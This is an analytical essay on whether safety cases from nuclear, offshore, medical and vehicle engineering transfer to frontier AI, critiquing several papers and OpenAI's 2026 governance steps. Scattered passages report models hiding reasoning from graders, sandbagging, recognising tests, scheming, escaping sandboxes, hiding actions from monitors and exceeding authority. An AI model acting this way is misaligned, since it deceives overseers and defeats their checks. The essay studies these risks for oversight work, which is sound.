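They expect developers to move down this list as AI becomes more capable. An inability argument, for example, depends on testers who think up ways to cause harm, design easier tasks that any system capable of the harm could do, and show that the AI fails those tasks even after being trained on them.

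Seven months later, Buhl and colleagues also pointed to safety cases in other industries, this time including autonomous vehicles. They wanted developers to write a safety case before major decisions, such as whether to release a model, and governments to consider using safety cases to check compliance with safety rules. Their sketch of a safety case for a current model sets a limit of one in ten million a year on the chance of an event that kills 1,000 people or more.

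The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) told policymakers that developers of aviation, medical devices and defence software "are required to make 'safety cases'", and suggested that safety cases could be useful for general-purpose AI too.

Feakins and colleagues traced how the idea spread. Both the *International AI Safety Report* and the Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of research priorities, rely on Clymer and Buhl to define a safety case. The UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research programme in 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind referred to them in their safety policies. None of the AI safety case papers that Feakins and colleagues list had been formally peer reviewed, which they attribute to the field's pace.

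### Three readings of the precedent

A list of industries that use safety cases can support three conclusions of very different strength.

The weakest version of the argument is that frontier AI developers may adapt the safety case because other fields have done so. The earlier adaptations do support this. The FDA and UL both altered the method, and nobody owns the term. Even severe critics such as Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) acknowledge, in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, that engineers often have to adapt their safety methods when a new technology brings new hazards. But an adaptation can be permissible and still be bad, as it would be if one hospital simply copied another's safety case.

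A stronger conclusion is that an adaptation is legitimate if it keeps the core of the method, so the details of each precedent matter. The FDA kept an independent reviewer who can reject a pump but replaced ALARP with comparison to an existing device. UL kept the explicit argument and strengthened upkeep, but let the developer decide how much risk is acceptable. Anyone who cites these fields to support safety cases for frontier AI then has to show which parts the AI version keeps, and either justify omitting the rest or offer a substitute.

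The strongest conclusion one could draw from the precedent is that safety cases work in other industries and will therefore work for AI. This depends on two claims, and the evidence for both is weak. The first is that safety cases work elsewhere. Habli and colleagues found that proponents of safety cases had relied on theory and "plausible, common-sense arguments", with little systematic evidence. The second is that frontier models resemble oil platforms and pumps in the ways that made safety cases useful there. An engineer can explain why a relief valve opens, but Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that even developers lack a comparable understanding of their models' inner workings.

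Neither founding paper claims that other industries' use of safety cases shows that the method works. Clymer and colleagues report only that industries use safety cases. Buhl and colleagues write that there is "little empirical evidence for the efficacy of safety cases", although they add that practitioners mostly consider them effective. Still, a reader who learns on the first page that nuclear power and aviation use safety cases may well conclude that they work.

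### What the citations support

The citations behind these claims vary in quality.

| Claim | Source given | What the record supports |
|---|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues: six British industries use safety cases | A 2016 review by Mark Sujan and colleagues, written for healthcare | Use, but the review also noted the lack of empirical evaluation |
| Buhl and colleagues: safety cases have spread to security | The 2017 York paper by Hawkins and colleagues | Guidance and promising experiments, but no wide use |
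| Buhl and colleagues: safety cases have spread to autonomous vehicles | Waymo's 2023 paper | One company's account of its own method |
| *International AI Safety Report*: medical device developers are required to make safety cases | Four sources, none of them the FDA's guidance | The FDA recommends safety cases, and only for infusion pumps |

The claim about medical devices is the most serious error because it presents a recommendation as a legal duty. Its four sources are an Ada Lovelace Institute blog post about monitoring AI after release, Kelly's article on managing safety cases, a 2005 comparison of risk management standards, and the paper by Clymer and colleagues, whose introduction describes the use of safety cases but not a requirement to use them. England's NHS comes closer to requiring safety cases, but its standards cover digital products and their legal force is disputed. A table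 elsewhere in the *International AI Safety Report* is worded more carefully, describing safety cases as "common in many industries".

In the same sentence, Bengio's team write that a safety case shows that a product does not exceed "maximum risk thresholds set by the regulator". That does not describe most of the regimes covered so far well, because neither ALARP nor the FDA's comparison with existing pumps sets a single maximum. Their claim about defence is correct, since the MOD writes the requirement into its contracts.

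For vehicles, Buhl and colleagues go further in their executive summary and call safety cases "common" in the industry. In October 2024 the public evidence for that was mostly Waymo's method, frameworks from Uber ATG and Aurora, and a voluntary standard. Buhl and colleagues also write that "many companies" in aerospace and autonomous vehicles use safety cases to make decisions, manage risk and build trust. They cite two sources for this, the Waymo paper and a 2001 conference paper, *Space shuttle RTOS bayesian network*.

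The core precedents still hold, because published rules do require safety cases for nuclear sites, offshore platforms and British military equipment. But each of the three inaccuracies makes a recent, mostly voluntary adaptation look established. These voluntary adaptations are the closest precedents for frontier AI, because AI companies also began writing safety cases without a regulator that could reject them. The AI literature describes them less accurately than the other precedents.

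### The York reconstruction

In March 2026, Feakins and colleagues set out the argument from precedent in four lines, paraphrased here:

- Fact: safety-critical industries have used safety cases.
- Premise: those industries offer useful techniques that people can carry over to frontier AI.
- Conclusion: people should use safety cases to assure frontier AI.
- Condition: if nobody carries over any relevant technique, the premise no longer supports the conclusion.

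This reconstruction rightly emphasizes what engineers do while they prepare a safety case, because the benefit comes from that work. The fact that other industries use safety cases does not by itself justify using them for frontier AI. A company that adopted only the name could not cite the nuclear industry's experience as support.

However, Feakins and colleagues are a little unfair to the papers they criticise. They write that both papers depend on industries having used safety cases "successfully", but the word is not in either passage they quote. Their condition is also so weak that the AI papers already meet it. It fails only if AI researchers carry over no relevant technique at all, yet Feakins and colleagues found that every article they surveyed drew on safety-critical methods or literature in some form. The real dispute is therefore over which techniques are indispensable.

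Their own answer is mainly the management of hazards throughout a system's life. Engineers who build an aircraft engine make decisions at every stage to reduce the chance of harm, and the safety case records and justifies them. Testing the finished engine by firing birds at it is only one step. They argue that AI safety cases have mostly tried to show that a completed model is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong with it. Such a case comes too late to influence the model's training data or design, so it resembles Kelly's "apologetic" safety case, which is written after the design is final.

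The criticism fits Clymer and colleagues, who focus on deployment decisions and say only that their framework could be adapted to training decisions. It applies less well to Buhl and colleagues, who tell developers to sketch the argument when they plan a training run, use it to choose safeguards, and update it after release. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this advice but consider it too brief.

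They also found signs that the narrower version is spreading. Bowen and colleagues (2025), who wanted AI companies to publish more test results, argued that under British defence standards a developer needs only one compelling safety case, after which "testing can stop". The MOD expects the opposite, as the Nimrod project should have made clear. AI researchers who learn what a safety case is from papers about releasing models could easily make this mistake.

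Two of the York criticisms are weaker. Clymer and colleagues recommend that regulators review "risk cases" alongside safety cases, and Bengio's team repeated the advice. Feakins and colleagues object that the MOD considered risk cases and rejected them, and that Haddon-Cave, who invented them, meant them to replace safety cases. But Haddon-Cave wanted "Risk Case" as a better name for the developer's own document, whereas Clymer and colleagues mean a case against the system, written by its critics, so that a regulator can weigh both sides. The MOD's decision to keep the old name does not count against that idea, which would help with the confirmation bias that worries Leveson.

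The York group also objects to turning safety cases into "hard standards", because the method grew out of a move away from fixed rules. That history is correct, but Clymer and colleagues recommend hard standards only "where appropriate", and even Cullen saw advantages in specific rules.

Some people in AI would rather not use safety cases at all. Ryan Greenblatt (2025) argued that companies should instead publish reports on the risks of their models, because he expected that arguing for safety would have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that people would think less clearly. Feakins and colleagues reply that he has rediscovered the old complaint about "paper safety". They say a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development, but this answers his objection only if companies write safety cases that way.

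### Whether the borrowed name loosens risk limits

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, make a more political objection. They write mainly about military uses of AI, and they argue that developers have redefined terms such as "safety case" in ways that let developers choose their own level of acceptable risk.

They start with Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer who helped to found the study of technological risk. Starr separated estimating how large a risk is, which is a job for technical experts, from deciding how much risk to accept, which society does through its elected representatives and regulators. In this scheme a safety case comes last, because it is meant to show that a system meets a limit somebody else has already set.

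Engineers follow this order when they use safety integrity levels, which grade how reliable a protective device must be. Suppose a pressure vessel would burst once in ten years without protection, and a regulator tolerates one burst in 50,000 years. The device must cut the risk 5,000-fold, so it can fail on no more than one demand in 5,000. That puts it in the third of four levels, which covers reductions of 1,000 to 10,000 times. The engineer then writes a safety case to show that the device meets this requirement.

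Khlaaf and Myers West found the order reversed in Google DeepMind's safety framework, which describes the developer using a safety case to set the target for how robust its safeguards should be. They also criticise claims such as "the model will not cause large-scale catastrophe", because nobody has defined "catastrophe" or attached a probability to it. In a footnote, they object to letting "AI advisors" decide whether a risk is acceptable. The deference arguments of Clymer and colleagues also involve such advisors.

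The two founding papers give example risk limits, and the gap between them shows why it matters who sets the limit. Clymer and colleagues suggest 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe over a deployment period. If that period is a year, their limit is 10,000 times the one in Buhl's sketch. Both numbers are only illustrations, but a model could meet the first limit and exceed the second by a wide margin.

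The choice of scale matters as much as the number. Starr distinguished the risk to each individual from the risk of a single event that kills many people. A 0.1% yearly chance of an event that kills 1,000 people, in a country of 300 million, adds about one in 300 million to each person's yearly risk of death. That is below the upper limit of one in 10,000 that Starr suggested for nuclear power, and below even his lower design target. The AI system therefore looks extremely safe on the individual scale but is unacceptable on Buhl's. Engineers cannot decide which scale to use by testing the model.

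The objection is strongest in defence, where British and American military standards already set limits on tolerable risk. An official who sees the words "safety case" may assume that an AI system meets those limits and approve it. For a general chatbot, it is less clear that anybody has loosened a limit, because no authority had set one. The fairer complaint is that the familiar name hides the lack of a limit. To their credit, Buhl and colleagues say that regulators typically set the objectives, and they describe the British system of tolerability limits and ALARP.

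Khlaaf and Myers West suggest that people can use the notation of claims, arguments and evidence for general reasoning, as assurance cases do, without calling the result a safety case. Similarly, Feakins and colleagues argue that if AI developers carry over none of the techniques, they should find another name for presenting evidence at release. Security engineers set a helpful example by calling their version a "security assurance case", which told readers that they were arguing for a different property.

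Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who have both worked on assurance cases for decades, raised related concerns in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025). They worry that AI developers draw the system boundary too narrowly, say too little about which risks are tolerable, and lack theories that would justify confidence in how a model will behave. They still recommend assurance cases, but they warn that critical systems need orders of magnitude more confidence than everyday software does, and that everyday methods do not provide it.

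Buhl's example limit is a yearly chance of catastrophe below one in ten million. To show this from its operating record alone, a developer would need about 30 million years without a catastrophe, by the same rule that gave 275 million miles for self-driving cars. The argument therefore has to rest almost entirely on understanding why the model could not or would not cause a catastrophe.

### Replies from the defenders

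The defenders can fairly say that early safety cases were thin in every field. Kelly found British industrial cases full of fault trees with no argument, the FDA was unimpressed by the first pump cases, and the best-known security example left out the attacker. Buhl and colleagues expect the same for AI and call early cases "somewhat experimental". They advise decision-makers not to rely on them until the methods are more robust, but they want developers to write them now because doing so will improve the methods.

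Whether early safety cases improve seems to depend on who reads them. Pump makers got better at writing them within about two years, while the FDA was questioning their submissions and could refuse to clear their products. NHTSA only posted links to vehicle companies' self-assessments, and it knew of no company that had updated its full report. Security cases were still uncommon thirteen years after researchers began to publish on them. A thin first attempt therefore deserves much more patience when a reviewer is pressing for a better one.

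A second reply is that the safety engineers themselves want to reform AI safety cases, not abandon them. Feakins and colleagues call the AI literature "immensely influential" and consider it valuable for thinking about the risks of releasing a model. They also wrote their own sample argument in GSN, which covers development, release and the period afterwards. They do not claim that everything in safety engineering transfers to AI, and they expect many of its numerical methods to work poorly for general-purpose models.

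Ibrahim Habli, who co-wrote that critique, had already led a more constructive attempt in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, published in March 2025. BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded". Under this approach, a developer weighs safety alongside other ethical concerns such as privacy and fairness, connects the technical evidence to the social setting where people will use the system, and starts from established practice, including attention to context and effort in proportion to risk. Habli and his co-authors intend it for every kind of AI, from a narrow medical tool to a frontier model. One co-author is Mark Sujan, whose review of six industries Clymer and colleagues had cited as their precedent.

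The BIG argument is good evidence that experienced safety engineers think the method can be extended to frontier AI. It is a proposal with illustrations, so it does not show that a developer has used it successfully, and it supports the second reading of the precedent better than the third. It has at least reached the same readers as the earlier papers by Clymer and Buhl, which are listed with it in the references of the second update to the UK Government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), published that November.

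Perhaps the best reply is that the case for AI safety cases does not depend on precedent alone. Buhl and colleagues compare safety cases with specific rules and list the conditions that favour safety cases:

- Experts do not know which precise rules would make the technology safe.
- Rules would soon be out of date and slow to change.
- Developers know much more than regulators do.
- The risks are high.
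- There are only a few developers, and they can afford the cost.

They think most of these conditions hold for frontier AI, though they note that experts disagree about the size of the risks. This argument would be worth considering even if no other industry had written a safety case.

It also has a drawback, which Buhl and colleagues acknowledge. If nobody knows which rules to write, a reviewer has little to measure a safety case against, and the developer's greater knowledge makes the reviewer easier to persuade. They conclude that a capable reviewer is essential, and that AI may need one even more than other industries do because the judgments will be more subjective.

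Buhl and colleagues add that a safety case can be useful even when nobody can write a convincing one. They argue that developers should not release a sufficiently dangerous system until an adequate case exists, so a failed attempt is a reason to wait. British law applied this principle offshore by making it an offence to run a platform without an accepted case. For AI, Buhl and colleagues ask developers to commit to withholding a model until its safety case has passed internal review, and ask governments to "consider" using safety cases to check compliance. With internal review, the company that wants to release the model also decides whether its safety case is good enough.

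## What frontier AI safety cases have kept, dropped and added

Clymer, Buhl and their colleagues had sketched parts of AI safety cases. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) developed one argument from the top claim to the test results. They came from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). Their argument is that a system is not capable enough to pose an unacceptable cyber risk. Developers already relied on such inability arguments without spelling them out.

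### From the top claim to a test score

The template uses a notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence, which is simpler than GSN. In condensed form, the argument runs as follows.

- Objective: Deploying the AI system poses no unacceptable risk.
  - Claim 1: It poses no unacceptable cyber risk. (Other branches would cover weapons of mass destruction and loss of control.)
    - Claim 1.1: It poses no unacceptable risk through conventional cyberattacks.
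      - Claim 1.1.1: It cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" in finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical national infrastructure.
        - It scores below a threshold on two sets of exercises, one in finding weaknesses and one in exploiting them. Evidence: test results and an independent review of them.
        - The exercises and the threshold are adequate. Evidence: experiments with people of each skill level, and expert opinion.
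        - The testers brought out the system's full ability. Evidence: a record of the prompts, tools and extra training they tried.
    - Claim 1.2: It poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. Evidence: a monitoring programme, a protocol for revising the case, and a protocol for taking the system offline.

In "capture the flag" exercises, the solver has to break into a computer system to find a string of characters that the tester has hidden there. Suppose there are 40 exercises, and non-experts with only an internet search solve 5 on average, while apprentices solve 16. If non-experts using the AI solve 15, the claim is true, but better tools around the model would make it false if they improved the results by 10%. If the developer sets its limit at 10, the results would have to improve by 60% to match the apprentices'. Goemans and colleagues recommend conservative thresholds for this reason.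 Other companies may keep their improvements secret, and a hostile state may have its own collection of vulnerabilities on which to train the model.

The most doubtful step is the choice of attacker. Goemans and colleagues tell developers to test at least the easiest attacks, because a system that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. But an expert knows what to ask and can spot a wrong answer, so a system that confuses a beginner might still save an expert weeks of work. Goemans and colleagues partly allow for this by asking for separate tests of automated agents, which a skilled attacker could build from the model.

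They also admit that their claims are binary, so a supported claim is treated as certain. If the conclusion depends on ten independent claims and the developer is 95% sure of each, it should be only about 60% sure that all ten hold. They chose a qualitative top claim because they thought nobody could yet reliably measure a frontier model against a numerical risk limit.

The template's best feature is its list of "defeaters", reasons why a claim may fail despite the evidence. For example, testers under commercial pressure may choose exercises that the system does badly, and a developer has strong incentives not to shut down its own product. Waymo records counter-arguments in a similar way, but Goemans and colleagues put theirs in a public template that any critic can use against a developer.

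### A claim with no argument

Feakins and colleagues object that Claim 1.2 rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between. That is true of the diagram, but Goemans and colleagues argue in the text that nobody can test for an attack nobody has imagined, so the developer has to watch for one and react.

Writing that reasoning into the tree exposes a larger problem. A monitoring programme supports the claim that the developer would notice a novel attack, not that there is no risk of one. A claim that fits the evidence is that the developer would stop a novel attack before it does unacceptable harm, which depends on timing. If the developer needs two days to notice an attack and one to take the system offline, the claim holds for an attack that spreads over a month but fails for one that does its damage in an afternoon. Goemans and colleagues list this as a defeater, and add that a developer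 cannot take an open-source model offline at all because other people have copies.

### Hilton and colleagues' proposal

Benjamin Hilton, who co-wrote the template, and colleagues at the AI Security Institute published a broader proposal in 2025. According to Feakins and colleagues, it addresses the risk assessment behind a safety case and includes steps to take during development. It also divides the work into separate cases, such as a "pretraining safety case" for the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Hilton and colleagues leave basic questions open, including which notation to use and what the top claim should be.

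Feakins and colleagues think that separate cases obscure how one stage affects another. Their worry is justified, although the division is practical because a developer deciding whether to start training has no model to test yet. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers monitor it for signs of misbehaviour. If the software that grades a model during training penalises bad intentions in this reasoning, the model may learn not to write them down. A deployment case that relies on monitoring then fails because of a decision that belongs in the training case. Separate cases can work if each lists the assumptions it takes from the others.

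They also report that Hilton and colleagues imply that arguments about an organisation's culture matter only for less capable systems. Feakins and colleagues argue the opposite, and evidence from other fields supports them. Investigators blamed weak safety culture for the Tempe crash, and a more capable system gives a careless organisation more ways to do harm.

### When inability stops being true

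Developers of the most capable models could not rely on the cyber inability argument for long. In July 2026 AI agents belonging to OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In October OpenAI disclosed that its agents had found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used compression tool, that could let attackers run their own code on other people's computers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A developer can hardly claim that such agents are unable to help a beginner find a vulnerability, so it has to argue that safeguards would stop the agents or that the agents would not try.

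Clymer and colleagues had predicted this shift from inability arguments to control and trustworthiness arguments. It makes safety cases harder to write, because an inability argument needs only one kind of test, while a control argument has to cover every safeguard and the ways an AI system might get around each one.

### Thresholds in company policies

Most developers' promises are in their frontier safety policies, which describe how a company will test its models for severe risks and what it will do about them. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies that had published such a policy.

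Under OpenAI's policy, described in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model has "High" capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" capability if it could open unprecedented ones. Before deployment, a model at the High level must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model at the Critical level must also have them during development.

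Capability thresholds are the clearest addition to the method. A relief valve's strength does not change while engineers decide how much evidence they need, but an AI developer may learn during training that its model has become much more dangerous. A threshold sets in advance the point at which the company should stop and demand more evidence, but it does not specify how much evidence is enough.

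Developers also publish system cards for specific models, such as Anthropic's for Claude Sonnet 4.5, that report test results and safeguards. Feakins and colleagues see an implicit risk argument in these documents. To make it explicit, developers would have to state what each result is supposed to prove and what evidence would show that it does not.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September 2026, the same month that one of its research models used a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required" before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". It doubted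 that AI safety cases could yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

The technical guidelines fall into three groups, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes:

- Alignment: reviewing training data, penalising models that cheat, tracking whether they recognise tests, and hiding their step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders.
- Containment: attacking the company's own sandboxes, the sealed environments in which models train, with partly trained versions of the model.
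- Monitoring: keeping transcripts that nobody can alter, and running a live monitor that alerts a person and pauses the run.

The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, also lists the operational rules, which include written dissents, approval by the research lead, the Head of Safety and the Chief Scientist, and investigations after incidents. He thinks full implementation would put the company "miles ahead" of current practice, but would still not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He would also count an escape attempt as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. This is a good suggestion because blocked attempts are much more frequent than successful ones and can show that a claim about the model's intentions is false, much as Wagner and Carlan's leading indicators do for trucks.

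The guidelines are mainly a list of precautions. Like the buffer overflow pattern, they describe what a developer should do but include no claim about a particular model, such as how likely it is to escape during a given run. OpenAI presents them as parts of a future safety case and says it is still working on a framework.

OpenAI's guidelines answer the complaint by Feakins and colleagues that AI safety cases concentrate on the moment of release. Goemans and colleagues had acknowledged that earlier decisions matter too, but built their template for deployment. OpenAI has started with training, and its guidelines leave out internal and external deployment. But they apply only after pretraining, so they don't cover the stage when a developer could, for example, remove material about biological weapons from the data.

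Training resumed on 1 October, three days after the statement. The Straits Times' account of the restart describes a security overhaul and break-out tests by teams of agents, but not a safety case. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before public release.

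### Who decides

| Document or process | Who judges the result | Power of outsiders to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber inability template, 2024 | Nobody, because it does not cover a real model | None |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2025 | An internal advisory group recommends; management decides | None described |
| OpenAI's training guidelines, September 2026 | Research lead, Head of Safety and Chief Scientist | None described |
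| OpenAI's stage reviews, November 2026 | OpenAI staff; the internal advisory group may review, and a board committee may oversee | None described |
| OpenAI's embedded assessments, November 2026 | Four outside organisations evaluate models and safeguards | None described |

The second row comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The last row comes from OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The protocols cover a secure workplace inside the company, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication, but none of their headings refers to a power to stop a model.

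Internal review has led OpenAI to delay or cancel work. OpenAI reported that in August it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it studied smaller ones. In September it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been less honest than its predecessor about its own actions and more likely to exceed its authority. The company gave something up in both cases, and these decisions are better evidence of a working process than any framework, although the same managers could have decided otherwise.

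Outside reviewers have also found faults. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, discovered an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes. An offshore inspector could have withheld acceptance until he had checked the fixes.

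### The seven features

Developers analyse hazards, but they narrow the list. Clymer and colleagues count only catastrophes, meaning thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask when a model that pursues the wrong goal becomes a hazard on that definition, and who decides. OpenAI's framework fully tracks a risk only if it is measurable and meets several other conditions. In April 2025, the fully tracked risks were biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, while long-range autonomy and the undermining of safeguards were in a category for further research. The escapes of 2026 look more like the risks in the research category. Limiting the list to measurable risks keeps the testing credible, but it also delays work on the risks that people understand least.

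The explicit argument survives in the research templates. It is weaker in company documents, which consist mostly of procedures, thresholds and results.

The defined system and context of earlier safety cases are hard to keep for frontier AI. Goemans and colleagues say a full case should specify the kind of release, for instance whether users get the model itself or only access to it over the internet. The kind of release determines how people obtain the system but gives little information about what they will use it for.

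Nobody outside the AI company sets the acceptance criterion. Goemans and colleagues assume that somebody else has already decided how much risk is acceptable given the benefits, but no authority has. OpenAI decides for itself when it has "sufficiently" minimised a risk. According to The Decoder, OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as overall risk does not rise. The FDA's equivalence test has a similar weakness, since a poor product already on the market makes the next one easier to defend.

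Developers have kept more of the earlier practice on upkeep than on anything else, and may have added to it. The template includes one protocol for revising the case when threats change and another for withdrawing the system. Under European rules, OpenAI commits to reconsider its reports on its most capable models at least every six months, and must revise them if further training changes a model's capabilities, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. Offshore operators also had to keep their cases current, but oil platforms do not gain new abilities between inspections as models can.

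Frontier AI has identifiable duty holders. Blockport names OpenAI Ireland Limited as responsible for compliance in the European Union and OpenAI OpCo LLC in California. The training guidelines call for three named posts to sign, though signing is useful only if the signatories also answer for the consequences.

None of the arrangements in the table lets an independent reviewer reject a safety case. The lack of this power did the most damage elsewhere, because pump makers improved their safety cases when the FDA could reject them, while NHTSA's voluntary reports hardly changed.

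### Problems that earlier fields had not met

Three properties of frontier models might explain a departure from earlier practice. The table shows how far other fields had already faced them.

| Property | Security | Infusion pumps | Automated vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bounded use | Partly: attackers use products in unintended ways | No: a known task, patient group and setting | Partly: open roads, but within stated areas and weather |
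| No human or product baseline for harm | Yes: no usable rate of attack | No: an existing pump | No: human crash rates |
| May behave differently under test | No, although attackers adapt after the test | No, although test users may be unusually capable | No, although test routes may be unrepresentative |

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains why unbounded use matters. Engineers traditionally design a system to a specification, list its hazards and test it against fixed requirements. Developers of a frontier model discover what it can do after training, and its abilities can change with the prompt, further training or the tools that users attach. A hospital that builds on somebody else's model may not control when that model changes. It is therefore much easier to make a safety case for a bounded product built on a frontier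 model, such as a program that only summarises patient notes, than for the model itself.

Lee and colleagues note that many AI safety arguments try to show that a system is no worse than an existing one that nobody formally certified. Human crash rates can serve as a baseline for autonomous vehicles, but frontier AI lacks an equivalent because nobody has counted how often people cause the catastrophes in question. Goemans and colleagues do use a human baseline, but it measures skill. Evidence that a model makes a beginner as good as an apprentice is not enough to predict how many attacks will follow.

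Security faced the problem of a missing baseline before frontier AI did. To deal with it, the carmakers' cybersecurity standard uses a feasibility rating, which is similar to AI developers' measurements of capability. Neither determines how much risk to accept.

### A system that recognises the test

Engineers had long worried that tests might not resemble real use. With frontier models, the system might also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Volkswagen's diesel cars did this, using software that detected official emissions tests and cut pollution only then. But Volkswagen's engineers wrote that behaviour deliberately and could have removed it, whereas a model might acquire it in training without anybody intending it.

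Goemans and colleagues include the possibility of "sandbagging", in which a system deliberately underperforms. In 2024 they thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of it. Two years later, OpenAI told developers in its guidelines to track whether models recognise tests and to set limits beyond which training stops. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before he left, warned that the newest models may aim for a good score on alignment tests and act differently in live use, according to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*.

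Suppose that a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks, but recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves perfectly in those. Testers will measure a rate of 0.1%, and running ten times as many tests will make them more confident in the wrong answer. The same problem affects a result that Feakins and colleagues cite as an implicit argument for reduced risk. OpenAI and Apollo Research used a new training method to cut the rate of scheming (a model covertly pursuing its own goals) from over 10% to under 1%. The fall counts fully towards a safety case only if the model did not get better at noticing the test.

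Developers have partial remedies. Goemans and colleagues suggest training a model directly on the tasks, which should reveal an ability it is hiding, though they concede that this can fail if the training examples are poor. Monitoring real use also helps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported that limited use by the company's own staff had revealed failures its tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access and built new tests. The account does not imply that the model was hiding anything, but it does show that a safety case based only on tests before deployment would have been wrong.

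### What the law asks for

The laws that OpenAI says it is aligning with do not seem to impose a general duty to make a safety case. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, explains how the company meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It deals with assessing and reducing catastrophic risks from models released to the public and, in some cases, those used inside the company. The act and the code require developers to write reports, which could hold much of the evidence for a safety case.

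In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national safety requirements based on capability. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi.

Feakins and colleagues warned against turning safety cases into fixed rules, but they also want industry standards for particular AI hazards, like the integrity levels for protective equipment. They complain that AI developers have no established rules from which to derive their safety requirements. The two positions are compatible if the standard sets the level of protection and the developer argues how it meets that level.

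Choosing how to measure capability will be difficult. In December 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed that companies prove they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set capability limit, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They would base the limits largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that different laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published figures. The proposal resembles the offshore rule that an operator must make its case before it proceeds, but it does not settle who would enforce the limits or what role governments would play.
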